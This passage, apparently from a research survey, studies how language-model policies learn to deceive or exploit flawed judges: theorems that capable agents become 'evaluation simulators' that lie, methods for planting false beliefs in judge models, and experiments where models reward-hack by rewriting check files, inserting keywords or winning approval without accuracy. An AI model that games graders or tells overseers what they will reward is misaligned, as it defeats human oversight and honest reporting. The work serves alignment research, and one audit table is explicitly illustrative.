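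The diagram also includes a probability for each value of each circle. A distributional shift is a change to some of those probabilities, such as a new batch of passages in which fewer cherries are in the rose family. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every possible shift. They call the agent robustly capable if each of those policies earns the highest expected reward available.

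Their definitions of truthfulness and honesty use two versions of the diagram, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it equals the real value of Y. It is honest if no other value of Y is more probable under the agent's version, given what the agent has seen.

An honest answer in this sense is a best guess without a measure of confidence. An agent that gave the rose family a 40% chance and two other families 30% each would be honest if it just answered "rose".

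### Learnable and noisy mistakes

A judge can make mistakes without making false answers the best policy. Friedl and colleagues distinguish learnable mistakes from noisy ones by comparing two guesses that someone with the agent's information could make: the answer most likely to be true and the answer the judge is most likely to give. If these differ for some question during training, the judge makes learnable mistakes. Otherwise, its mistakes are only noisy, and an agent maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess at the truth.

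Rewarding false answers more than true ones is a stricter condition than systematic error. Suppose a judge is wrong about 40% of fruit questions and nothing else, and nothing in a question shows whether it is one of the 40%. The error is systematic because it depends on the topic, but the judge is more likely to be right than wrong about any given fruit question. True answers therefore earn more reward on average, and the model cannot learn the mistake.

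Whether a policy can learn a mistake also depends on what information it receives. An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) shows this, although it was designed for another purpose. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1, and agreeing earned a score that varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the scores were evenly spread, agreeing also earned 1 on average, so a model with no information about the score couldn't raise its average reward by changing its answers. Its rate of wrongly agreeing was 47.4% before training and averaged 47.9% afterwards. When the prompt described how much the grader favoured agreement, six of nine training runs produced a model that adjusted its answers to the description.

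### Theorem 5.1: learnable mistakes in training

Theorem 5.1 states that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because such an agent is the evaluation simulator. For example, a judge may believe that cherries belong to the palm family when the passage places them in the rose family. The reward is 1 only if the policy's answer matches the judge's, so "palm" has the highest expected reward, and a robustly capable agent gives that answer.

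Friedl and colleagues must still show that the agent doesn't believe its answer. They build on an earlier theorem, which says that an agent can respond optimally to every shift only if it has an accurate model of the world. If the information in front of such an agent settles the question, as the passage does here, the agent's best guess must be "rose", so it is lying when it gives a different answer.

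This agent is the policy in the table that answers falsely only on the affected facts, since no policy can average more than 0.9 from that judge. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest, so a single question with a learnable mistake is enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't predict how often the agent will lie, which depends on how many false beliefs the judge has.

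Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made the argument informally, with people as the judges. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond, and asked how to train it to report a theft that the security camera had missed. One possible system, the "direct translator", reports what it has worked out for itself. Another, the "human simulator", reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. If the people who supply the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistake.

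### Theorem 5.2: flawless feedback in training

Removing every error from the training feedback would not guarantee honesty either. Theorem 5.2 covers a judge that makes no mistakes on the training questions but would make some on other questions. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the judge believes. If the judge is always right in training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent with either goal earns full reward. The best answers differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the training contains none. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. Later it examines code with faults too subtle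 for the engineer to find. The model will flag this code if it learned to recognise faults, but pass it if it learned to predict the engineer.

Models can confuse goals in this way outside question answering too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

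In Theorem 5.2, "indifferent" means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem shows that rewards for behaviour can't separate the two, but not how likely training is to produce the simulator. It also doesn't apply to a training method known to favour honest agents.

The fruit policies trained without any fruit questions never encountered the judge's planted errors, and they learned to answer truthfully. To simulate the judge on fruit, they would have needed information that its beliefs about fruit were reversed, and their training data contained none. The simulator in the proof has this information because it is optimal on every question, including those absent from training. Policies trained on human verdicts may be closer to the simulator's position, since the text they were trained on includes a great deal about what people tend to get wrong.

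The theorem also applies to a policy trained against the clean judge. If that policy answers truthfully, it may be reporting its own beliefs or predicting the clean judge's beliefs. Only questions that the clean judge gets wrong can distinguish between the two.

### What the proofs take for granted

Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all settings with one decision and one reward that meet two conditions. The first is that no single policy is best in every state of the world, which is true of nearly any question worth asking. The second is that the agent's decision affects nothing else that the reward depends on. The diagram meets this condition because the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge's view of the right answer. Human raters, however, are often influenced by the answers they judge. In Wen and colleagues' RLHF study, raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained,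 apparently because its answers had become more convincing. The theorem doesn't cover policies that win approval through persuasion, although they may be at least as worrying.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. These assumptions are reasonable for plant families, but less so for a question whose terms match nothing in the model's representation of the world, where it's unclear what an honest answer would be.

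Their formula for the reward assumes that the judge has an accurate model of the world and errs only when it lacks information. They admit that this assumption is too generous, and it clearly doesn't fit a judge that believes bananas are green. But the proof of Theorem 5.1 requires only that the judge's wrong answers be predictable, and planting a false belief makes them predictable.

### Policies that fall short of the optimum

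The least realistic assumption is that the agent is optimal. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and the policy begins with habits from its original training. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a rare false answer to an affected question in the table grows in proportion to the square of its probability, so an answer that starts at zero never appears. By my calculation, an answer that starts at one in a thousand takes more than eight times as long to reach a probability of one half as an answer that starts at one in a hundred.

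*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws that would have earned reward, because they never tried the behaviour during training, and that they stay closer to what they learned from text. In the addition experiment by Harris and colleagues, three of the nine runs kept the model's original habit of agreeing, even though the prompts showed when disagreeing would earn more reward.

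Supervised training can also produce a model that does not fully copy the judge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the predictions of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One proposed explanation is that training ended before the stronger model had fully absorbed the weaker one's errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that a model's prior knowledge can correct errors that are more complicated to fit than the truth, while errors that follow a simple rule tend to survive. A planted error such as "say the opposite about fruit" may be unusually easy to learn because the rule is very simple.

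Christiano and colleagues also expected that a training method that favoured honest answers when the data were perfect would still do so when the data contained a small enough number of mistakes. They reckoned that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest system, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. The fruit experiment was far above that rate, since even the mixture with the least fruit was a quarter fruit.

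Longer training may bring policies closer to the agent in the theorems. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, as reinforcement learning on capabilities continued, its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, over the same kind of training, came to follow hints about what earned reward more than it followed direct instructions. Neither result involved a judge with planted false beliefs, but working out what a grader rewards is much of what an evaluation simulator needs to do.

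## Choosing the facts and building the mistaken judge

A false answer earns a model more reward than the true one only when the judge is more likely to accept it. To make this happen on some facts and not others, experimenters choose which facts the judge should get wrong before they choose a method for misleading it, because not every method works on every fact.

### Four conditions on the facts

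The policy should already have learned the facts, or its false answers may come from a lack of knowledge. This is a particular risk with small models. Hofstätter and colleagues asked models the same question in several wordings, and models up to the original GPT-3 answered no more consistently than chance, perhaps because they hadn't learned the answers.

The remedy is to test the policy on the claims before training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* took 300 false claims from each of two public collections, kept those that the untrained model rejected, and chose 25 per collection that were clearly false. A screen like this can be too strict for reinforcement learning, which needs the policy to sometimes produce the false answer. Lyu and colleagues had a similar shortage of wrong answers, so they mixed some into a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement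 learning.

Popular misconceptions are poor choices for the judge's false beliefs because the policy may already repeat them, leaving the judge little to change. The clean judge may share them too, and would then mark falsehoods as true. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around falsehoods that people commonly repeat, found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. That was in the GPT-3 era and may not hold for current models. If it does, a larger policy in a comparison of model sizes could look more corrupted by the judge only because it started with more misconceptions.

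The answers should also be easy to check. A program can tell whether a policy gives the baking temperature of a cake as 350°F or 450°F, but it takes an expert to assess a claim about how Roman concrete repairs itself. For longer answers, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model decide whether each response fitted the true or the false version of a fact, and dropped the ambiguous ones. Dropping ambiguous responses can skew a comparison if one model gives more of them than the other. On events after its training data ended, their original model refused to answer about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned one. A policy trained against a mistaken judge might well learn to hedge, so vague answers and refusals should be counted separately.

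Finally, the false facts should not change the answers to the control questions, which the judge must still grade correctly. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and the belief altered its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. If that fact were a target, questions about those planets could not serve as controls. Questions from a remote subject avoid this problem, but they may differ from the targets in other ways, as the ordinary questions did in the fruit experiment. Using two sets of controls is safer, one from the same subject that doesn't depend on the false fact and one from other subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some support for testing both closely and distantly related questions. After training on political conversations, a model's views shifted less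 on less closely related questions, but the shifts still affected a test of gender bias.

### Well-known facts are harder to plant

The first condition conflicts with the judge's needs, since a fact that every model knows is also one that a judge is reluctant to give up. Slocum and colleagues sort false facts into four groups by how plausible a model finds them beforehand:

- Events after the model's training data ended, on which it has nothing to contradict the claim.
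- False versions of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as the gravity law.

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. For most measures of belief, this probability accounted for close to 60% of the variation between facts. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

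The best facts to use are specific dates, numbers and events that the policy reliably gets right but that could easily have been otherwise. Egregious falsehoods, such as that bananas are green, are harder to plant in the judge. False beliefs about events after the training cutoff are easy to plant, but they are useless here if the policy doesn't know about those events either. Experimenters can measure the policy's accuracy on the true version of each fact and the probability the judge initially gives the false version, then keep the facts that are high on both. This is easier if the policy and the judge start from different models.

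### Reversing the labels

Reversing labels, as in the fruit experiment, needs only a labelled data set, and the clean judge's training can differ only in the labels. Plausibility matters less because the judge learns how to grade and doesn't need to accept any account of the world.

The resulting error is a rule about a topic, and it applies to any question the judge treats as part of that topic. A judge trained on fruit questions might or might not reverse its verdict on a question about tomatoes, so experimenters would have to test this. Experimenters who want a narrower error can label one chosen falsehood as correct and every other wrong answer as wrong.

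### Training the judge on invented documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning comes closest to giving the judge a false belief. Slocum and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them once. The standard recipe mixes 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents costs roughly $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model.

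The researchers planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first tested whether the belief spread to other tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, or factor it into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether the belief survived a challenge, such as four rounds of argument with another model, and whether probes found that the model represented the claim as it did true statements.

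The beliefs did well on all three, except for the egregious ones. Direct edits to the model's weights rarely produced a belief that spread. A stricter probe still separated most of the planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, though it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The invented documents have quirks that a probe can detect, such as frequent words for surprise, so this separation doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods.

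One of the failures is especially relevant to judges. The model with the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find what was wrong with a text stating it. Grading an answer is more like criticising a text than solving a problem, so a model can pass a direct test of belief and still fail to apply the false belief when it grades. Longer reasoning seems to be less of a threat, since up to about 1,200 tokens of it made almost no difference to the planted beliefs of another model, Qwen3-32B.

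Models usually adopted a belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though egregious falsehoods took more. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim directly, while realism and reputable sources made little difference. Training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for distantly related ones. Experimenters could therefore use varied documents to instill a broad false belief and paraphrases to instill a narrow one.

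A planted belief may also fail to come up while the judge is grading. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that recalled the planted information when asked but did not use it during the test. Making the documents closer in content to the test helped, as did leaving out the web pages and special opening tag that Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations. The belief has to come up often enough that the judge misgrades the target facts, but not so often that it spoils the controls. Documents about examiners marking cake recipes might help, but the closer they get to showing verdicts, the more the method resembles training on reversed labels.

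This training can damage a judge in other ways. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2 to 10% of responses from one model, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish, and some of their models did worse on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Experimenters should train the clean judge on the same number of documents about the true version of each fact. If they used the original model instead, they couldn't separate the effect of the planted error from the effect of this damage.

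### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Putting the false claim in the judge's instructions would be much easier, but Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt may change what a model believes or may only give it a role to play, and that it is hard to tell which. Simple questions don't distinguish the two. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a model told to pretend that a false claim about honey was true scored 100% on all four of the usual measures of belief, outscoring a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents.

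A judge that only pretends to hold a false belief can give the intended rewards, but it may stop pretending when challenged. In debates run by Slocum and colleagues, models given a claim only in their prompt often abandoned it. A policy that argued for the true answer might therefore persuade such a judge to accept it, reducing the reward for the false answer during training.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to get a stronger effect by training one model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. Each training example had a fact in the tag followed by an invented document that assumed it, and the model learned to predict only the document. The training set also included true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations with an empty tag, an irrelevant fact or no tag at all. After training, the tag held facts from outside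 the training set.

The more facts the model had trained on, the more readily it accepted new ones. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts. The paper defines this rate as the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag. However, an appendix that excludes responses citing the prompt gives about 0.54 for 100 facts and 0.76 for 4,000, so the headline figures may include some of those responses. In a separate test with 40 facts, using more than 100 documents per fact added little.

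When users pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly seemed to be following the tag. It acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. This matters less for a judge than for a study of belief, provided the judge's verdicts are consistent.

One advantage of the method for these experiments, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the same weights can serve as both judges. The model is the mistaken judge when the tag contains a false fact and the clean judge when it contains the true version, so general damage from training affects both. Experimenters could also train two policies against judges with different false facts, and use each policy as a control for the other. They would need to check that each false belief appears only with its tag, because when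 the researchers trained on documents alone, without the ordinary conversations, the model often asserted the false facts even with no tag.

### Adding a bonus or a rule

The two remaining methods change the reward without changing what any model believes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use two judges. One grades the answer normally. The other looks for a single feature and returns b, which is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The policy's reward is

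clean score + αb,

with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. Because the researchers record the clean score separately, they can see at every step whether the policy is improving or only collecting the bonus.

These features can appear in a good answer, but a false answer replaces the true one. Suppose the second judge rewarded a planted falsehood instead, and the clean judge gave 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones. With α at 0.5, the falsehood would score 0.5 and the truth would score 1, so training would favor the true answer. The falsehood scores higher only if α is larger than the difference between the clean scores, which is 1 here.

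Egashira and colleagues instead wrote errors into a program that checks arithmetic. One rule accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword, and another accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Other rules rejected correct answers written in English or in a common format. A version for cakes would accept "450°F" and reject "350°F". The experimenters know exactly what the error is, but it applies only to what the rule covers. Unless they also write a rule for Celsius, the program won't treat 232°C as equivalent to 450°F.

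### What each kind of judge can show

| Method | What the judge gets wrong | Does the error reach related questions? | Matching clean judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Answers on a topic | Only within what it treats as the topic | Same training with correct labels |
| Invented documents | A particular claim | Often, if the claim is plausible and the documents vary | Same training on the true claim |
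| Model trained to accept tagged facts | The claim in the tag | Often, but less reliably under challenge | Same model with the true fact in the tag |
| Bonus from a second judge | Nothing factual; it overpays a feature | No | The first judge alone |
| Rule in a checker | Whatever matches the rule | No | The checker without the rule |

After training a policy only on direct questions about baking temperatures, experimenters can ask it how much heat a baker's oven gloves must withstand. A judge that believes the correct baking temperature is 450°F would expect an answer based on that belief, even though the policy has never been graded on this question. If the policy gives that answer, it may be predicting the judge's beliefs, as an evaluation simulator would, or it may have come to hold the false belief itself. A judge that follows a keyword rule has no further belief to predict, so using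 one can show that a policy exploits a pattern, but not that it has worked out what the judge thinks.

The definition of deception also requires someone who can hold a false belief, which a person reading the answer can do but a keyword-matching program can't. A rule or a bonus is better for studying how quickly policies find errors, or how to detect them, because the experimenters know exactly where the error is.

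### Auditing the judge before training

Overall accuracy says little about whether a judge is ready. Of two judges tested by Lyu and colleagues, the one with 97.9% accuracy accepted a lone "{" as the solution to 63% of math problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on only 13%. An audit has to measure how often the judge accepts each kind of answer:

1. Fix the judge's prompt and settings, and use the same ones in training.
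2. For each target fact, prepare the true answer, the planted falsehood and a different falsehood.
3. Write related questions whose answers depend on the target fact, with one answer that follows from the truth and one that follows from the falsehood.
4. Add true and false answers to control questions, both from the same subject and from others.
5. Put the questions and answers in several wordings, and include answers written by the policy. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, acceptance of one particular string could differ by up to 67 points from the average for its type.
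6. Give everything to the clean judge as well, and count unreadable verdicts from either judge separately from rejections.

The numbers below are illustrative. They describe an invented judge trained on documents about a set of false facts, including the one about cakes.

| Questions | Answer | Mistaken judge accepts | Clean judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts, standard wording | True | 8% | 96% |
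| | Planted falsehood | 93% | 3% |
| | Different falsehood | 6% | 3% |
| Target facts, other wordings | True | 15% | 95% |
| | Planted falsehood | 86% | 4% |
| Related facts | Follows from the truth | 46% | 93% |
| | Follows from the falsehood | 58% | 6% |
| Controls, same subject | True | 91% | 94% |
| | False | 7% | 5% |
| Controls, other subjects | True | 94% | 95% |
| | False | 5% | 4% |

If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the planted falsehood earns 0.85 more than the truth in the standard wording and 0.71 more in other wordings. Both gaps are large enough to train on. The judge also rejects other falsehoods about the same facts, which suggests that it holds a particular belief and isn't just reversing its verdicts.

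On related questions, the false answer has an advantage of only 12 points, so this judge's belief has barely spread to them. If the policy later answered these questions truthfully, that would be poor evidence that it couldn't predict the judge, because the judge hardly has a consistent view to predict. The experimenters could train a new judge on more varied documents, or limit their conclusions to direct questions.

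On the controls, the two judges are within three points of each other. Each row of the table covers 100 answers, so the margin of error on a rate near 90% is about six points either way, and a gap of that size could be chance. A gap of 20 points would mean that the planted error had spread to the controls or that training had damaged the judge.

Another useful check is whether the judge accepts both versions of a target fact. Such a judge's error rate on false answers could be as high as the one in the table, but the policy would gain little from lying.

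Højmark and Scheurer recommend checking planted knowledge at several points during the model's training, which also shows whether more documents would help. Once the policy starts training, its answers will drift from the wordings in the audit, so the experimenters should repeat the audit on samples of its new answers.

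## Which of the judge's errors the model learns to exploit

In reinforcement learning, a false answer that would earn full reward has no effect on training until the policy happens to write it. An audit can show that a judge accepts "450°F" as the baking temperature for a cake, but the policy may never give that answer.

Suppose a policy gives the false temperature once in 100,000 answers. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers, so the policy would give the false temperature less than once on average, even if every question were about cakes. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general limit, since the policy's starting behavior restricts what reinforcement learning can explore.

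Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this limit in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to build an expression that hit a target number, and could edit the files used to check it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned through reinforcement learning alone to change the target number, and at its peak cheated about 60% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began cheating only after supervised fine-tuning introduced it, but then reached about 96%, always by rewriting the check. According to Gupta and Joshi, 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, but only two of the six models trained on them went on to cheat.

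### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues turn this condition into a number that experimenters can calculate before training. Suppose the policy writes N answers per step, a share p of them follow some pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern at a rate FPR. The pattern's exposure is

N × p × FPR,

which is the average number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training.

In one experiment, the policy wrote 256 answers per step to maths problems. Before reinforcement learning, 2.13% of its answers did no maths and cited an invented authority to claim they were correct. The judge accepted 61% of these, so the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. Another 0.59% of the answers claimed to be correct and mentioned a proof without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began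 exploiting the first pattern at step 60, although an audit of the judge alone would have flagged the second as the bigger danger because the judge accepted it more often.

The full study covered 14 such patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish and instructions addressed to the judge. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of them by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of supervised fine-tuning, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared at each percentage once. This let them separate the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's leniency.

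In 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, a pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produces it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

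The three runs without added patterns ended with no exploitation, whereas all three matching runs with added patterns had some. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies exploited it. On hard problems, policies exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of training steps before it began, and in the main runs the policy never came to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Before exploitation began, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers that fit the pattern it went on to exploit.

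The judge has more influence later in training. In a second run with the same two patterns from the calculation above, the false claim of authority again came first, at step 50. The mention of a proof began to spread rapidly at step 70 and had replaced it by the end. Once most of a GRPO group uses a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, an answer that it accepts 90% of the time scores above the group's average. But the policy must still be producing that answer, and in the first run it had stopped.

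The evidence comes from one small policy, and in the main runs the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that a prediction based on exposure would differ from one based on the judge's leniency or one based on the policy's habits. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

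### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge's errors only on the hard set of problems, where the original policy solved about 17%, and not on the easy set, where it solved 76%. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of these pairs the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy one.

The likely reason is how GRPO scales rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

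√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. Under this version of GRPO, which uses the sample standard deviation, an accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The judge also rejects an exploit some of the time, and each rejection pushes the policy away from it. The average push is proportional to

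(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

so a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%, the result is about 1.0 when q is 0.2 and slightly below zero when q is 0.64. On easy problems, a genuine attempt simply does better.

The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, and Lyu and colleagues didn't train on sets drawn from a single one. But *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found something similar in 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. Policies began cheating earlier when they saw the easy problems first than under many other orderings. The researchers suggest this is because the hard problems are then left until late in training, when few correct programs compete with the cheats. Asking for more answers per problem could also make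 cheating start earlier, presumably because a rare cheat is more likely to turn up.

### How much is left to chance

Exposure ranks the patterns within a run better than it predicts how runs will compare with each other. Deng and colleagues define the onset of cheating as the first step at which the policy cheats in at least half of its answers. Some policies that cheated more often before training reached onset later than policies that had cheated less, and onset also varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

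*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found such variation between runs that differed only in random seed. Gemma-3-12B-it served as both policy and judge on school maths problems, and the judge had no answer key. In three of five runs, the policy's answers won more approval without becoming more accurate. The judge–truth gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63, and the judge's false-positive rate on wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such change.

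An experimenter who ran only those two runs would have concluded the judge was safe. If each run has a 60% chance of exploitation, the chance of seeing none is 16% with two runs and about 1% with five.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Exploitation doesn't always ruin a policy. Egashira and colleagues compared the effects of different planted errors by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct, and accurate grading raised this to about 90%. The researchers describe four outcomes:

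- Ideal training, in which the checker makes almost no errors.
- Delay, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate.
- Plateau, in which accuracy improves but stops short of that level.
- Collapse, in which accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

After training, they tested each model on 500 new problems. The figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

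| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
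| Accepts any answer containing the name of a programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

When the checker wrongly rejected answers, the models found ways around it. When it rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection program. Both models could then keep improving at arithmetic.

The checker accepted near misses, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so when every answer in a group earned the same reward, there was no training signal for improvement.

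The two keywords had very different effects because each changed how the models answered. When they used the polite word, the models opened courteously and then mostly did the sum properly, while the programming keyword led them to write code they couldn't run and make up its output. The same pattern of plateau and collapse appeared in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming keyword during training, so the judge's error about that keyword did not harm it.

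### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure how well a rewarded pattern fits with correct answers by its conditional advantage. If S is the set of answers containing pattern t, and A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have had under a perfect judge, then

C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question and gets two right. Under a perfect judge, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. A phrase's conditional advantage is then 1 if it appears only in the two right answers, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

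To test whether this predicts the outcome, they chose three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They trained a separate copy of OLMo3-7B for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the phrases gave these results:

| Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
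| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |

The first two phrases were almost equally poor indicators of a correct answer, but one was about twice as common as the other. The rarer phrase disappeared and the model learned arithmetic almost normally, whereas the more common one came to dominate and accuracy collapsed. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they started out rarer, and training plateaued.

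Whether the models exploit an error also depends on how consistently the checker makes it. When the checker accepted the programming keyword only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, although they learned much more slowly. When it accepted the keyword 50% of the time, they didn't exploit the error at all.

### How a judge with fewer errors can do more harm

A checker's error rate before training can be misleading. The checker's false-positive rate started out very low, but the models learned to use the programming keyword, which caused a collapse.

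The checker that accepted near misses provides a cleaner comparison. Suppose the right answer is 100. One version accepts anything from 90 to 110, and another accepts only 100 to 110. The second makes strictly fewer mistakes, but models trained against it did worse, especially OLMo. It seems to teach the model to overestimate, because the only wrong answers it accepts are too high, while the first version treats small errors in both directions alike.

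It is useful to record which wrong answers a mistaken judge accepts, as well as how many, because consistent errors can affect the policy more than random ones. Random leniency about baking temperatures would have little effect on the policy's answers, but a consistent preference for high temperatures could shift them, even if it affected fewer answers.

### Rewarding a style of answer

Egashira and colleagues used a program as the judge. Wang and colleagues used language models as judges, the second of which adds a bonus for a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (answering health questions), with one run for each combination of task set and feature.

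The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the step at which exploitation began. The researchers defined this as the point where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
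| Particular layout | Step 301 | Never |
| Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy missed two of the bonuses because blessings are rare in instruction-following tasks and rigid layouts are rare in health advice. They expect that the policy would find both bonuses with longer training, but they didn't test this. Adding the missing feature to a few fine-tuning examples, as Lyu and colleagues did with their patterns, would have tested the rarity explanation directly.

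Ordinary training may spread a feature that accompanies good answers before the bonus has much effect, which could explain the differences in timing. The odds ratio measures this association by dividing the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contained a blessing, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. Over the first 60 steps, the three features exploited earliest had ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, while the two cases of self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57.

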